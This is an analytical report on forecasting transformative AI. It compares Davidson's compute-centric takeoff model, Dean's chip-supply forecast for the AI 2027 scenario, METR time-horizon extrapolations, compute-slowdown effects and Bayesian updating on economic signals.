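Davidson's best guess was that automating all work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth of it, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. A comparison with brains suggests a small gap. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do far more, and a model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, needs roughly ten times as much compute. But AI is far better at some tasks than others, so it might automate a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest, as farm machinery did.

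| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no automation | 8 |
| Full model, no automation | 12 |
| Full model with automation | 5 |
| Median when all inputs vary | 3 |

For the last row, Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, and 80 per cent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2043. Cotra's method gave 2053 with the same training requirements.

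Chip supply limits growth in Davidson's model. At first, effective compute for the largest training run grows about fivefold a year, partly because developers use a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share can't rise further, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year.

In May 2026, the largest data centre had less than 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If a training run used that whole site, and the largest runs then grew fourfold a year while world capacity grew 2.5-fold, their share of capacity would grow 1.6-fold a year. After about seven years, the largest run would need every AI chip in the world. Growth in training runs would have to slow well before then, because developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

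### Objections to Davidson's model

The model leaves out data shortages and delays in putting AI to work. It also assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough for transformative AI with 2020 methods, so it can't represent a problem that only a new approach could solve.

Another weakness is that raising the model's estimate of how hard the hardest tasks are to automate can lower its estimate for the easiest tasks, which it shouldn't. Suppose a user raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 operations but leaves the requirement for 20 per cent automation at 10^32. The model then lowers the requirement for 5 per cent automation by a factor of about 12, and investment takes off roughly two and a half years earlier.

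Investors also appear to have acted earlier than those in the model, whose spending surges once AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. Davidson values those tasks at $3 trillion a year in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In 2026 the largest technology companies planned to spend more than $700 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate was about $135 billion. Revenue can lag behind what AI could do, but investors probably increased their spending well before AI reached the 6 per cent threshold.

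Crox put newer figures into the model, which moved its central scenario for full automation from 2040 to around 2030. Faster growth in effective compute alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the change came from assuming that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which implied a much lower requirement for full automation. That percentage is a judgement, so better chip data wouldn't settle whether 2030 or 2034 is the more reasonable date.

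### AI 2027's forecast of the chip stock

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many chips would be available in such a scenario.

He split growth in chip output into two parts. Computing power per unit of chip area would grow 1.35-fold a year, and the total area of AI chips produced would grow 1.65-fold:

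1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23

Dean rounds this to 2.25. He measured efficiency per unit of chip area because newer chips are also larger. He expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as powerful as the H100 but to use 2.4 times as much silicon. That would make it 2.5 times as efficient, a gain of about 35% a year over three years.

He expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production. The raw capacity of each would double every year, but more complicated chips would reduce that gain by a factor of 1.2, leaving growth of about 1.65-fold a year. After 2027, he expected a wafer shortage to cut growth in chip area to about 1.25-fold a year, and computing output would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

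The table compares his forecasts with the measurements in earlier sections. For spending, it counts three-quarters of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure as AI.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Measurement or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2026 | 40 million | 45–53 million, if sales grow 2.5-fold |
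| AI data-centre power, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | 20–25 gigawatts |
| AI data-centre spending, 2025 | $400 billion | about $310 billion (hyperscalers only) |
| AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | about $580 billion (hyperscalers only) |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only about 10 per cent too low, but two errors partly cancelled each other out. He started from a larger stock than Epoch AI counts, partly because Epoch AI leaves out chips sold before 2022. He also expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled.

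The figure for the end of 2026 is a projection that assumes chipmakers sold between 10 and 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 2.5 times as many in 2026. If a quarter of the chips weren't running yet, working capacity would be 34 to 40 million, and Dean's 40 million would look about right or slightly high. But he built his total from production figures, so chips sold are the fairer comparison.

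The spending forecasts are harder to judge because Dean tried to include every AI data centre in the world, while the measurements cover only the hyperscalers. SpaceX alone planned to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, some of it on rockets and satellites. Total AI spending for 2026 was therefore probably above his forecast of $600 billion. For 2025, companies other than the hyperscalers would have had to spend about $90 billion for the total to reach his forecast of $400 billion.

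Dean was wrong to think wafers were "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production before 2028, since TSMC named its own wafer supply as the main bottleneck in January 2026. His packaging estimate was much better. Equipment makers' figures show TSMC's CoWoS capacity growing 2.3-fold in 2025 and about 1.9-fold in 2026, close to the yearly doubling he expected.

None of this tests the scenario's main claim, that AI takes over AI research in 2027. The chip stock could grow exactly as Dean forecast and the claim could still be false, because it depends on what the chips make possible.

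### Anchors in revenue and time horizons

The *AI 2027* forecast treats revenue as the budget for compute. Dean expected the leading AI company to earn $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, and to spend $40 billion on compute in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. He expected its annualized revenue to reach $50 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July, so revenue seems to have grown faster than the scenario required.

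Forecasters can also estimate dates by extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Davidson values automating 20 per cent of cognitive work at $10 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of about $135 billion would reach that level in about four years if it kept tripling every year, or about six if it only doubled every year. This calculation needs no assumption about the brain, but few companies have ever kept tripling their revenue for that long from such a high level.

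The other anchor is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system succeeds at half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development when its horizon was between a few weeks and a few months.

METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours. Growing from 16 hours to a month of work, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate the growth would take two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and at that rate it would take ten months. Reaching three working months would take another 1.6 doublings, which would add about 11 months at the slower rate or five at the faster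 one, so the forecast depends more on the choice of trend than on the choice of threshold.

### If compute growth slows

Many forecasts extrapolate recent growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms to get 11.25-fold, which it rounds down to ten. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by about 100 experts, projected that if trends continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would use 10,000 times as much compute as those of 2023. That is about 3.7-fold a year, almost the same as the 3.75-fold from hardware and investment combined in *From AGI to ASI*.

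Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what would happen if such growth didn't last. Their argument has three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments to improve algorithms. If the supply of experimental compute grows more slowly, algorithms eventually improve more slowly too, in the same proportion.
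3. If training and experiments each get a constant share of compute, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in total compute.

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

These growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving the rate doubles the doubling time. Suppose compute doubles every six months and the time horizon every seven. If compute slowed to doubling every 12 months, the time horizon would double every 14.

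The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, under which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. In this forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time is delayed by seven years. This delay is longer because the 80 per cent target was further away, so more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown.

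As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in training compute. After allowing for differences between families and tests, a single relationship between compute and the time horizon explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. The relationship levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't treat the result as decisive.

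The model's main weakness is its assumption about experiments. If AI researchers could make good progress without more experiments, algorithms could keep improving after compute growth slowed. The model rules out a self-sustaining software loop by assumption, so its results can't be evidence against one.

Newer measurements also conflict with the model, which relies on the time horizon having grown at a constant rate. The doubling time has fallen by more than half since 2024, while compute growth doesn't appear to have accelerated nearly as much. Some of the recent gains probably came from new training methods and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Slower compute growth would probably still delay progress, but a delay of four or seven years is less certain than the formula suggests.

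### Updating on a signal

Someone who doesn't trust any of these models can still use chip data to adjust a probability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if transformation is coming ÷ chance of the signal if it isn't)

In this example with invented figures, a forecaster starts with a 25 per cent probability that AI will transform the economy, or odds of 1 to 3. They think fast growth in chip output has a 0.8 chance of occurring if a transformation is coming and a 0.6 chance if it isn't. Seeing fast growth therefore multiplies the odds by 1.33 and raises the probability to 31 per cent. They give sustained productivity growth of 5 per cent a year only a 0.3 chance if a transformation is coming, because the growth may arrive late, but a 0.01 chance otherwise, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 30.

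| Signal | Chance if transformation is coming | Chance if it isn't | Probability if the signal appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in chip output | 0.8 | 0.6 | 31% | 14% |
| Sustained 5% productivity growth | 0.3 | 0.01 | 91% | 19% |

Chip output is a weak signal of transformative AI because an investment boom alone would also raise it. Sustained productivity growth of 5 per cent a year in a rich country would be a stronger signal, since few things other than a very important technology could cause it.

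On these numbers, the absence of fast chip growth would lower the probability by 11 percentage points, while its presence would raise it by only six. Someone who expected a software loop on existing chips would change their estimate less either way, because they would consider fast chip growth about equally likely in both cases.

How much productivity figures should change a forecast also depends on their date. If a transformation were coming but had only a 5 per cent chance of showing up in productivity by 2026, ordinary figures for that year would lower the probability of a transformation only from 25 to 24 per cent.

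### Counting the same evidence twice

Chip sales, packaging orders and capital expenditure usually rise together, since one purchase adds to all three. If each has a 0.8 chance of rising when transformative AI is near and a 0.6 chance when it is not, a forecaster who treats the three rises as independent evidence would raise the probability that it is near from 25 to 44 per cent. But if the second and third always accompany the first, they add no evidence, and the probability should rise only to 31 per cent.

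Forecasters can avoid the mistake by asking how surprising each signal is given the ones they have already counted. Suppose chip sales have grown quickly. High capital expenditure might then have a probability of 0.95 if a transformation is coming and 0.90 if it isn't, so seeing it should raise the probability of a transformation only from 31 to 32 per cent.

Crox, Dean, *From AGI to ASI*, and Whitfill and colleagues all use data from Epoch AI, so their agreement that effective compute has been growing quickly is much weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be. An error in Epoch AI's data could affect several of these forecasts, though not always in the same direction.
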